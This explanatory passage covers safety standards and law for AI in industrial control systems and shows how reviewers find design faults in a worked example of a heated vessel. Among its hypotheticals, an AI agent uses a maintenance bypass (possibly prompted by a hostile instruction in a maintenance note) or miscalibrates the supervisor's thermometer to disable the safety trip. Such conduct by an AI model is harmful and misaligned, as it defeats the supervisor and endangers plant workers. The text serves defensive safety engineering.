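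The IEC has been working on a third edition for several years, but it was still a draft in 2025. A project whose contract names the 2010 edition remains bound by that edition's wording, whatever the third edition changes.

### Separation and bypasses in process plants

IEC 61511 applies the general standard to process plants, such as refineries and chemical works. Its second edition (2016) hardly needs to mention AI, because it restricts what a designer may claim for any ordinary control system that does not itself meet the standard. Two of these restrictions are numerical:

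- The designer may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, which is about 11.4 years.
- The designer may not claim that the control system, used as a layer of protection, reduces risk by more than a factor of 10.

Suppose the vessel's operator will accept a rupture once in 1,500 years, as in the IEC's example. If the network's failure is what starts the accident, the operator has to assume that this happens every 11.4 years, even if the network has never failed in a trial. The rest of the protection must then reduce the risk by

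1,500 / 11.4 ≈ 132

A single separate safety function that did this would need to meet SIL 2. Training does not change the figure, so the standard effectively rules out the single-channel design for this vessel, although it does not name that design.

IEC 61511 also requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. A device whose failure would both upset the process and disable the protection, such as a vessel's only thermometer, may serve both systems only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The ISO 13577 series, which covers industrial furnaces, is stricter. It requires the protective system's sensors to be separate from process control, so that one bad reading cannot affect both.

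IEC 61511 allows operators to bypass a safety system while the plant runs, under certain conditions. The designer must set a maximum time for the bypass, and a hazard analysis must have shown that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. Bayer's operators, who routinely bypassed interlocks during startup, could not have met these conditions.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, directly addresses AI in safety functions. India has adopted it unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It gives an example scheme that classifies AI by how a system uses it and by how well engineers can assure it.

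| Usage level | Role of the AI | A case from the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A learned supervisor that cuts the heater |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that warns of a drifting thermometer |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system (with or without automatic decisions in the result) | A model that helps engineers to choose the trip point |
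| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | The network that runs the heater, because its mistakes determine how often the supervisor has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A scheduling program in an isolated part of the computer |

The second scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component with existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can add requirements and tests that are sufficient. For Class III, no known method is sufficient. Under TR 5469, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III, although the software libraries they use may be Class I.

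The table lists no acceptable set of methods for a Class III component at levels A to C, so a network does not automatically qualify even for level C. Notes to the table also require learning to finish during development at levels A to C, and allow learning in operation only at level D. Under this scheme, the vessel's network could keep learning while it ran the heater only if engineers could show that the learning had no effect on the safety function. This requirement is stricter than the theorem of Wan and colleagues, which also holds for a controller that changes during operation.

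TR 5469 favors a sound, failure-tolerant architecture over improving the quality of the AI alone. It describes a supervision function that keeps the AI within a safe envelope, but warns that overly simple limits can make the whole system behave like the limiter and remove the benefit of using AI. For plants that respond slowly, it recommends barrier functions rather than fixed output limits, and a detector that intervenes while a safe state is still reachable. The monitor may use AI if the designer can justify its independence from the main system.

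None of this is binding, because a technical report contains only information. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025 and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, so assessors could check conformity against it, but following it would remain voluntary.

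### Ladkin's objection to TR 5469

Ladkin, a system safety specialist, argues that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system. The report generally divides AI into a model, which contains knowledge about the world, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce something like a prediction. It treats the algorithm as ordinary software, much like a library, with no safety role of its own.

An adaptive controller does not fit this description. NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls so that the pilot could keep flying normally after damage. In such a system, the part that would correspond to the algorithm contains the network, embodies the application's goals and commands the actuators, so a wrong output can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that the report's considerations do not apply to adaptive control, and that electrotechnical standards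 still do not deal with it adequately. Ladkin also objects that the report relies on the word "algorithm" without defining it, while the IEC's vocabulary has two different definitions.

The objection is convincing as far as the report's account of AI goes, but it does less damage to the advice on architecture. Ladkin writes that any safety function for an adaptive controller has to sit between the controller and the actuators. TR 5469's supervision function can sit there too, and it does not depend on how the controller divides into models and algorithms. (The report also gives "prediction" only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges.)

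Ladkin instead asks how accurate a learned component has to be, and on which inputs. A model that answers queries needs to be accurate on the queries that other software will actually send it, while an adaptive controller needs to be accurate on every input in its operating envelope. That is very hard to achieve for a controller without a supervisor.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulation has the firmest rules on independence, and in the United States they are law. General Design Criterion 24, part of the federal licensing rules, allows a protection system to share a component with a control system only if the rest of the protection system still meets every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement when that component fails or is taken out of service. If this rule applied to the vessel, its controller could use one of the protection system's four thermometers, provided the other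 three met those requirements by themselves.

The regulations also incorporate the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems. It requires that credible failures in other systems cannot stop the safety system from working. Its rules on bypasses are automatic:

- The system must prevent anyone from activating an operating bypass when plant conditions do not permit it.
- If conditions change while a bypass is active, the system must remove the bypass, restore the permitted conditions or start the protective action.
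- A protective action, once started, must continue to completion, and only a deliberate act by an operator may return the system to normal.

The last rule is a latch with the force of law.

More detailed guidance on digital communications, issued by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff in 2009, advises that a safety channel should not depend on any information or resource outside its own division. The processor performing the safety function should also not wait for replies or accept interruptions from outside that division. This is advice, so an applicant can propose another method but must then convince the regulator.

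In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to carry out a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months. The wording described here was in force when the revision began, so an applicant now has to check what has replaced it.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation standards focus more on describing sound designs than on prohibiting unsound ones. ASTM F3269, a voluntary practice first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, describes how to use runtime assurance to limit the behavior of a function too complex to verify in the usual way. The 2021 version extends the practice to other aircraft.

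Rules for the learned components themselves are less settled. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposals on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and consulted on them into early 2026. Its earlier guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval. SAE International and EUROCAE had a joint aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324, in draft in 2025. Its first issue covers only models that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service. These texts therefore neither cover nor prohibit a controller that learns in flight, and its developer has no agreed route to approval.

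For road vehicles, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers may split a strict requirement between two parts, for example by giving a complex controller an ordinary grade and a monitor the full grade. The parts must be sufficiently independent, and the split is invalid if one fault can defeat both.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends this framework to AI. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article in Embedded Computing Design, reports that the document appeared in late 2024 and does not replace ISO 26262. Developers have to define the conditions in which the AI can operate safely and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. They also have to document where the training data came from and how well the model works on data outside that set. The document is a publicly available specification, a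 step short of a full ISO standard.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles whose third edition came out in 2023, requires the developer to argue in a safety case that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists hazards and pitfalls that the argument has to address, but does not prescribe an architecture. A company could in principle make the case for an end-to-end network with no checker, but it would need other evidence for every part of the argument that a checker would have supported.

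None of these documents bans the single-channel design for cars. China's mandatory standard for driver assistance comes closer to prescribing a structure, because its draft requires the car itself to avoid a closed lane at roadworks.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The clearest legal prohibition is in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers industrial machines, robots and many vehicles that do not use public roads. It replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to law firm Gowling WLG's briefing *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026).

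The regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. It forbids any change to settings or rules, by the machine or an operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. More generally, according to Gowling WLG, the machine must stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. A supervisor that raises its own threshold after every needless stop would break the ban, but one that only lowers its threshold probably would not, because the ban concerns hazardous changes.

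A learned safety component is still legal if it passes a third-party assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that need one. Two of them concern machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function. Gowling WLG reads this as covering any machine that uses machine learning for safety. The wording may be narrower, since a network that stops learning before sale does not obviously evolve. On either reading, the two categories exclude a network that runs the machine but has no safety function.

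The regulation also requires human supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts, but does not allow it to replace automatic protection. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders remotely. The remote controls may only start the machine, stop it and move it to a safe position. They must work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must not be able to run when remote supervision is inactive.

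### The amended AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, but it does not ban any control system structure. Its duties for high-risk AI, which include risk management, human oversight and accuracy, are more relevant to control systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, including safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part and taking full effect in 2028.

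A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. If it retrains the network, it will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The amendment also redefined "safety component" as a part that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Under the explanatory text, AI that only optimises performance does not meet the first condition. The vessel's network only optimises performance, so its status depends on whether its failure would endanger people or property. Its failure can rupture the vessel if there is no supervisor, but a sound supervisor limits the loss to a batch, which gives the manufacturer a reasonable argument that the network is not a safety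 component. On this reading, which no regulator has yet confirmed, how much of the law applies to the network depends on the structure of the system.

The amendment moved the AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with risks at work, the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

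Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that machinery makers will have no equivalent AI rules for two years, and that voluntary standards cannot create protections missing from the law. Its concern about content is reasonable, but its concern about delay is weaker because the AI Act's own duties for products would not have started before August 2028 either. The Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous self-modification also applies from January 2027, well before the new requirements arrive.

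### Official advice on language models

In December 2025, nine cyber security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical processes. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that language models can invent plausible but false information. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments.

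The agencies do not object to all learned components near the plant. They describe small, pre-trained predictive models running in local controllers, where they detect anomalies or help to maintain a known safe state. They place language models mainly in business networks, working on data exported from the plant. They also advise operators to:

- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop
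- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to control without AI
- provide a failsafe that returns any process using AI to conventional automation or manual control
- send data out of the plant's network, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into it

The guidance gives reasons for this advice but no measurements, and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Alhazmi's results from a simulated plant are a fair reason to reconsider how much a language model can do above the ordinary control loops, but not to give it the safety function.

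The advice about keeping people in the loop is the weakest part, because the agencies themselves warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Can a ban make a plant less safe?

Some learned functions prevent accidents that conventional equipment cannot. Social Europe describes a forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. A simple program with a laser scanner can detect an obstacle but may not distinguish a person from a stack of boxes. If a rule keeps the learned detector off the forklift, the driver is the only protection.

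Suppose a driver fails to stop for one in 1,000 people who step out, and the detector misses one in 10. If the misses are independent, both fail for one in 10,000, so banning the detector would lead to ten times as many collisions. The detector's advantage disappears if drivers come to rely on it and miss ten times as many people themselves.

This argument is strong against a rule that bans learned functions from safety equipment altogether, but much weaker against a rule that the design must not depend on them. TR 5469 reflects this distinction in usage level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the remaining risk unacceptable. The forklift's maker could add the detector, keep the conventional brakes and scanner, and claim no safety integrity level for the AI.

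Still, a company that can claim no credit for a learned function has less reason to pay for it, and third-party assessment makes it more expensive. The heaviest duties may fall on AI added to prevent harm, while AI that makes a forklift faster is not subject to them if its maker can show that its failure endangers nobody. Where engineers can fully verify a learned component, as they have for some small controllers, a ban based only on how it was developed has little justification. In such cases, IEC 61508's "not recommended" is more sensible than a prohibition because it lets the designer present the proof.

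### Which arrangements the rules exclude

| Arrangement | Main rules | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| A learned component commands the plant directly | IEC 61511's limits on claims for ordinary control; the agencies' advice | In effect excluded in process plants where the risk calls for a separate safety function; open to argument in cars |
| The controller can bypass the supervisor | IEEE 603 through US nuclear law; IEC 61511 | Firm, with conditions for maintenance |
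| Controller and supervisor fail together | General Design Criterion 24; IEC 61511; ISO 13577; ISO 26262 | Firm in nuclear plants and furnaces; elsewhere the designer can justify some sharing |
| Safety limits change by learning | EU Machinery Regulation | Prohibited by law from January 2027 if the change could create a hazard; no agreed route to approval in aviation |
| The intervention is late or the fallback unsafe | IEC 61511's requirements for a safe state and a response time | A binding requirement on the result, with no particular design excluded |
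| A person is the only safeguard | EU Machinery Regulation | Prohibited for autonomous mobile machinery; often legal elsewhere |

The most widespread rules protect the supervisor's independence and authority. Nuclear, process and automotive standards all contain versions of these rules, which apply whether or not the controller uses machine learning. Rules about the controller are fewer and less binding. For the vessel, an inspector could cite a binding clause against a shared thermometer or an unlimited bypass, but only advice against letting a language model set the heater power when a sound supervisor is in place.

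Samizo-AITL's bans on four design patterns have equally uneven support. Its ban on stop thresholds without defined numbers matches IEC 61511, which requires a safety function's specification to include its trip points. Its ban on language models in the control loop goes further than any standard or law described here.

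## Finding and repairing these patterns in a real design

A drawing of a control system usually shows it working normally, so all six patterns can go unnoticed. Reviewers find them by tracing the routes to each actuator, analysing each command, looking for shared causes of failure and injecting faults.

### The vessel under review

Suppose the operator of the example vessel adds an agent built on a language model. The agent plans each batch and writes the temperature set point, and the neural network sets the heater power to reach it. The original heater still warms the mixture by at most 0.5 °C a second, and the temperature can rise by up to 8 °C more after the heater is switched off. A supervisor on its own computer cuts the heater and opens the cooling valve at 191.5 °C.

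The agent, the network and the supervisor all read the same thermometer. To save the technicians time, the agent can also put the supervisor in maintenance mode, which lets every command through. The written procedure requires the operator to watch the temperature display while this mode is on.

### Tracing every route to the actuators

Reviewers start at the actuators and work backwards:

1. List every actuator. The vessel has a heater relay and a cooling valve.
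2. List everything that can change each actuator's state, including manual switches and loss of power.
3. List what can write to each of those, and continue until every route ends at a person, a sensor or an untrusted part.
4. Add the routes that carry no commands but change what happens to a command, such as mode flags, thresholds, calibration values and software updates.
5. Repeat all this for start-up, maintenance, restart after a power cut and any other mode.

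The reviewers then cross the supervisor out of the drawing. If a route still leads from an untrusted part to an actuator, the design has a bypass. They also look for any route from an untrusted part to the supervisor's mode, limits or sensor.

In normal operation the vessel passes the crossing-out test, because the only wire to the relay runs through the supervisor. But the agent has a route to the maintenance flag, and once that flag is set, the supervisor passes its input to the relay without checking it.

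Stray routes can also appear by accident. In *SafeDSE*, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) describe a program that searches for safe and economical ways to lay out software on processors. While developing it, they found that an old direct connection remained alongside a new voter, a component that compares several outputs, so output could reach the next stage without passing through the voter.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

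Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that could be dangerous even if no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to them. For the vessel, the loss is an injury and the hazard is a mixture above 200 °C.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, its commands and its feedback. People count as controllers.
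3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. This is called an unsafe control action.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action, and how a correct command could fail to take effect.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, which become the columns of a table:

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
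|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor cuts the heater | The mixture is at the trip point | No hazard, only a lost batch | The vessel has already left the recoverable set | The heater comes back on before the vessel has cooled |
| Agent writes a set point | The set point stays at 180 °C for a product that decomposes at 170 °C | The set point is above 200 °C | A higher set point arrives before the previous product has drained | Not applicable |
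| Agent starts maintenance mode | No hazard, because the heater stops when a technician unplugs the thermometer | The heater can still run | The mode starts before anyone has locked the heater off | The mode stays on after the repair |

The product that decomposes at 170 °C does not fit the only hazard on the list. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing. The reviewers add the missing hazard to the list, and the operator keeps that product out of this vessel.

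Reviewers must not delete an entry just because a safeguard exists. The supervisor would normally stop a batch with a set point of 210 °C, but the entry stays because the supervisor might not work, and in this vessel the agent can switch it off.

In the fourth step, the reviewers trace the control loop to look for causes. If the mixture reaches the trip point and the heater stays on, the thermometer may be stuck, the reading may be late, the supervisor may be in maintenance mode or the relay may have jammed. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action, which form the table's columns, are provably complete, but the table will still lack a row for any command missing from the drawing.

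### Dependent-failure analysis

An STPA drawing usually leaves out physical relationships, such as two computers sharing a cabinet. Dependent-failure analysis covers these. For each pair of parts that should back each other up, the reviewers list everything the two share and work out the worst effect of losing or corrupting each item. They also check whether a failure of one part could disable the other. They then remove each dependence, show that the resulting failure is safe, or estimate the probability of that failure, for instance with the beta factor.

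Leveson and Thomas give an example from aircraft batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not move to direct the smoke out effectively.

In the vessel, the network and the supervisor share a power supply, but the relay and the valve both go to their safe positions when power fails. The network and the supervisor also share a thermometer, which is a real fault because a stuck reading would give both the wrong temperature.

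The operator's display uses the same thermometer. When a technician unplugs the thermometer to replace it, the supervisor is in maintenance mode and the display is blank, so the operator is the only safeguard and has no temperature reading.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and comparing the response with a prediction. Testers might freeze the thermometer reading, delay a message, cut the power or restart a computer halfway through a batch. They should write down the expected response before the test, because almost any result can look reasonable afterwards.

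The most useful fault to inject when testing for these patterns is a hostile controller. The testers replace the agent and the network with a short program that sends the worst commands the connections allow. It commands full power in every cycle, writes the highest set point, requests maintenance mode and repeats any command that the supervisor rejects. It should also apply long and short bursts of heating, because the stored heat depends on the preceding cycles.

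This program reveals two problems when run with a harmless liquid in the vessel. In normal mode, the supervisor trips at 191.5 °C, but the sensor, computer and relay take 5 seconds in total to respond, so the temperature peaks at 202 °C. In maintenance mode nothing trips, and the testers have to switch off the mains.

Engineers can test their checking tools in the same way. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki corrupted 421 correct designs, for example by running a component at too low a safety integrity level. The first version of their verification program rejected only 191. It accepted the other 230, and the software then produced a safety argument for each of them. The verifier had relied on values supplied by the program it was checking. After they made it recalculate those values, it rejected all 421.

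### The faults and the repaired design

The review found three design faults and one tuning fault. A fault counts as a design fault if no settings would make the vessel both safe and useful.

**The agent can start maintenance mode.** This mode is a bypass in which the network commands the heater directly. Retraining could make the agent misuse it less often, but a new mistake or a hostile instruction in a maintenance note could still lead to misuse. By the rule of three, showing that the misuse rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 batches without misuse. At 1,000 batches a year, that would take 30 years, and the count would start again after the next retraining.

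**The supervisor, the agent and the network all use the same thermometer.** This is a common-cause failure. Retraining cannot help, because a stuck thermometer gives the agent the same reading whatever the real temperature.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, prove that if two situations look identical to a model but need opposite answers, it will on average get exactly one of the two right. They also tested four fairly small language models on 15 such pairs. In one pair, the same command set a machine's speed while a protective light beam was either clear or interrupted. No model got more than one pair right without the machine's state, but when the state was included, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. So the right information is necessary but not sufficient. A simple rule-based program got all 15 right, although the same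 rules had defined the correct answers.

**A person is the only safeguard during maintenance.** A better agent does not give the operator a temperature to read.

**The trip point is too high.** This is the tuning fault, an example of late intervention. The trip-point calculation gives 187.5 °C after allowing for a 2 °C sensor error and a 5-second delay, which retraining the agent does not shorten.

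The agent's access to the set point is not a forbidden pattern in normal mode, because the supervisor still limits the temperature. It needs a range check, however, since repeated bad set points would ruin batches and wear out the relay. The review also finds no learned safety limit, since the trip point is a fixed number and the 8 °C allowance is based on the most heat the element can store.

| Part of the design | Before | After |
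|---|---|---|
| Set point | The agent writes it straight to the network | A separate program rejects any value above 183 °C |
| Temperature readings | One thermometer for everything | The supervisor has its own, and also cuts the heater if the two differ by more than 4 °C |
| Maintenance mode | The agent can start it | Only a key beside the vessel starts it, and turning the key disconnects the heater |
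| Operator during maintenance | The only safeguard | Not needed as a safeguard, because the heater has no power |
| Trip point | 191.5 °C | 187.5 °C |

The reviewers then repeat the whole review on the new drawing. The hostile program can still ruin every batch, but it can no longer push the mixture past 200 °C as long as the supervisor and its equipment work.

### Questions for any design

| Pattern | Question that exposes it | Evidence to ask for | Repair |
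|---|---|---|---|
| A learned component commands the plant directly | What can reject its final command? | Wiring diagram; a log of rejected test commands | Put a supervisor and a fallback before the actuator |
| The supervisor can be bypassed | Who or what can change its mode, limits or priority? | Access rights for every mode; bypass records | Remove the controller's access; use a key and substitute protection |
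| Both fail together | Which single failure disables both? | Dependent-failure analysis; a test with a frozen sensor | Separate the sensors, computers and data |
| Limits change by learning | Which safety values can change after approval? | Version records; tests of the present controller and supervisor together | Freeze the limits, or let learning only tighten them |
| Late intervention or unsafe fallback | How far does the plant go after the worst possible trip? | Measured delays; a trip test at full power | Trip earlier, respond faster or change the fallback |
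| A person is the only safeguard | How long does the person have, and what can they see? | Response times, including the slowest; alarm records | Add an automatic trip |

British inspectors of major-hazard sites already look for much of this evidence. The Health and Safety Executive's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* lists hazard studies, safety requirements specifications, and test and commissioning reports. It calls for detailed inspection where an instrumented safety system is the only means of reducing a risk.

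### Choosing between sound designs

If several designs pass the review, the choice between them depends largely on cost and speed. SafeDSE takes a list of software functions with their safety integrity levels, a set of processors with prices, and a catalogue of safety patterns such as doer/checker. It finds the cheapest layout that runs fast enough and proves that no cheaper one exists within its model.

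A checker on the same processor core as the doer can catch systematic faults in the doer but not a random hardware fault, which could stop both. Moving the checker to a separate core lets it catch the hardware fault too.

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's main case study is a speech-processing program:

| Highest level required | Faults covered | Cores in the cheapest layout | Cost units |
|---|---|---|---|
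| SIL 2 | Systematic | 2 | 1,846 |
| SIL 2 | Random hardware | 3 | 1,857 |
| SIL 3 | Systematic | 4 | 3,365 |
| SIL 3 | Random hardware | 5 | 3,349 |
| SIL 3 | Both | 5 | 3,406 |

At SIL 2, covering hardware faults instead of systematic ones takes an extra core but adds less than 1 per cent to the cost. Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 adds about 80 per cent, mostly for more rigorous development. Using fewer cores can raise the cost, because all software sharing a core must meet the strictest level present unless certified partitioning keeps it apart. When Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki forced the SIL 3 design for hardware faults from five cores onto two, the cost rose from 3,349 to 5,506 units.

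A full duplicate of the doer can also be too slow. In the speech program, a duplicated pair that compares every result needs at least 340 time units per cycle, while a design with a lighter checker needs 235. Two simple rules for choosing the pattern before the layout were tested on nine cases. In six of them, the rules picked the full duplicate and missed the tighter speed targets. Allowing two cycles for the response to a fault removed the problem, so a designer should find out how fast that response has to be before making trade-offs for speed.

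The prices are illustrative and the running times are placeholders, so the comparisons are more useful than the totals. Some comparisons are also sensitive to the inputs. With hardware at four times its original price and no safety patterns, changing one row of a published cost table changed the cheapest layout from three cores to one.

SafeDSE also drafts a safety argument, a tree of claims in which each end point either cites a completed check or is marked as open. In three examples, checks supported 16 of 31, 19 of 39 and 33 of 53 end points, or 49 to 62 per cent. The open claims include whether the checker recognises a dangerous output, whether the plant reaches a safe state in time, and whether shared inputs, power or clocks could disable both parts. For the vessel, SafeDSE could confirm that the network and the supervisor run on separate processors, but the shared thermometer would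 remain an open question.

### How well the analysis methods work

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for these comparisons instead of giving figures.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only half of that claim. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart identified software safety requirements using one of three methods. STPA was more effective than fault trees, which work backwards from an accident, and failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from the failure of each part. But it took the most time. Experienced engineers might get different results.

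Because STPA takes so much work, researchers have tried to automate parts of it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to list hazards for an app that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. People then supervised the merging of duplicates, which left 50.

The quality of such lists varies. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) tested a model on a simple water heater, a system much like the vessel. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of the model's answers contained useful information. It also cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions listed by ChatGPT-4 needed correction, and another in which only 19 to 37 per cent of generated process-plant scenarios made sense.

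In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), repeated queries raised the share of correct STPA items that the models found until it levelled off at about 92 per cent, but the share of wrong items also grew. At 92 per cent, the models would miss four of a plant's 50 unsafe control actions, and reviewers wouldn't know which ones were missing.

Models do worse at judging how serious a hazard is. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on car industry hazard analyses, all about unintended drive force. The models were good at naming the people at risk, but the best scored only 0.261 out of 1 at assigning the ISO 26262 risk grade, on a measure that weights each grade equally. When the models had to write out their reasoning, they put 41 per cent of the cases that needed a safety grade into the category that needs none,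 up from 15 per cent. That error is dangerous because it removes safety requirements. Wu and colleagues trace many mistakes to missing details of the traffic situation and to poor judgments of whether a driver could keep control.

A stricter format prevents some omissions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates an empty entry for every command and every type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each entry or explain why it does not apply. They also applied STPA to such tools, whose typical faults include citing standards that do not exist, writing requirements too vague to test and keeping no record of which prompt produced which result.

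The order of work may matter as much as the tool. Siddique estimates that engineers who start from an AI draft spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking it, which leaves only 30 to 40 per cent for looking for hazards on their own. These figures do not come from an experiment with safety engineers, but the vessel's reviewers can easily take the precaution of completing their own table before a model suggests additions.

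### What reviews miss

Many control-system accidents begin with something nobody wrote down. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents by their primary cause:

- inadequate specification: 44 per cent
- changes after commissioning: 20 per cent
- design and implementation: 15 per cent
- operation and maintenance: 15 per cent
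- installation and commissioning: 6 per cent

The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats it unchanged, and the agency considers the lessons still valid. The percentages are only a rough guide because they are based on so few incidents.

No one can confirm before a plant starts that its hazard list is complete. As Siddique points out, some failures become known only through incidents, and companies often keep their incident records private. Reviewers can miss fewer hazards by including people who have operated and repaired similar plants. Once the plant is running, the operator should treat every unexplained trip as a possible sign of a hazard missing from the list.

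Later changes are harder to control when the plant has an AI agent, because a new permission can create a route without any change to the wiring. Suppose that six months after the review, an engineer lets the vessel's agent correct the calibration of drifting thermometers. If this includes the supervisor's thermometer, the agent can make 195 °C read as 150 °C, which restores the bypass. Any change that adds a route to the drawing therefore needs a new review. After a change to the model or its prompt, the operator should at least repeat the test with the hostile program.

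Drawings also leave out temporary cables, a supplier's remote access and improvised equipment such as the emergency air hose at Formosa Plastics, so reviewers have to walk through the plant, follow the cables and record the network traffic. They can also repeat the crossing-out test on the real vessel by disconnecting the supervisor's output to the heater relay and then trying every switch, screen and program that might turn the heater on. If the heater comes on, the drawing is missing a route.
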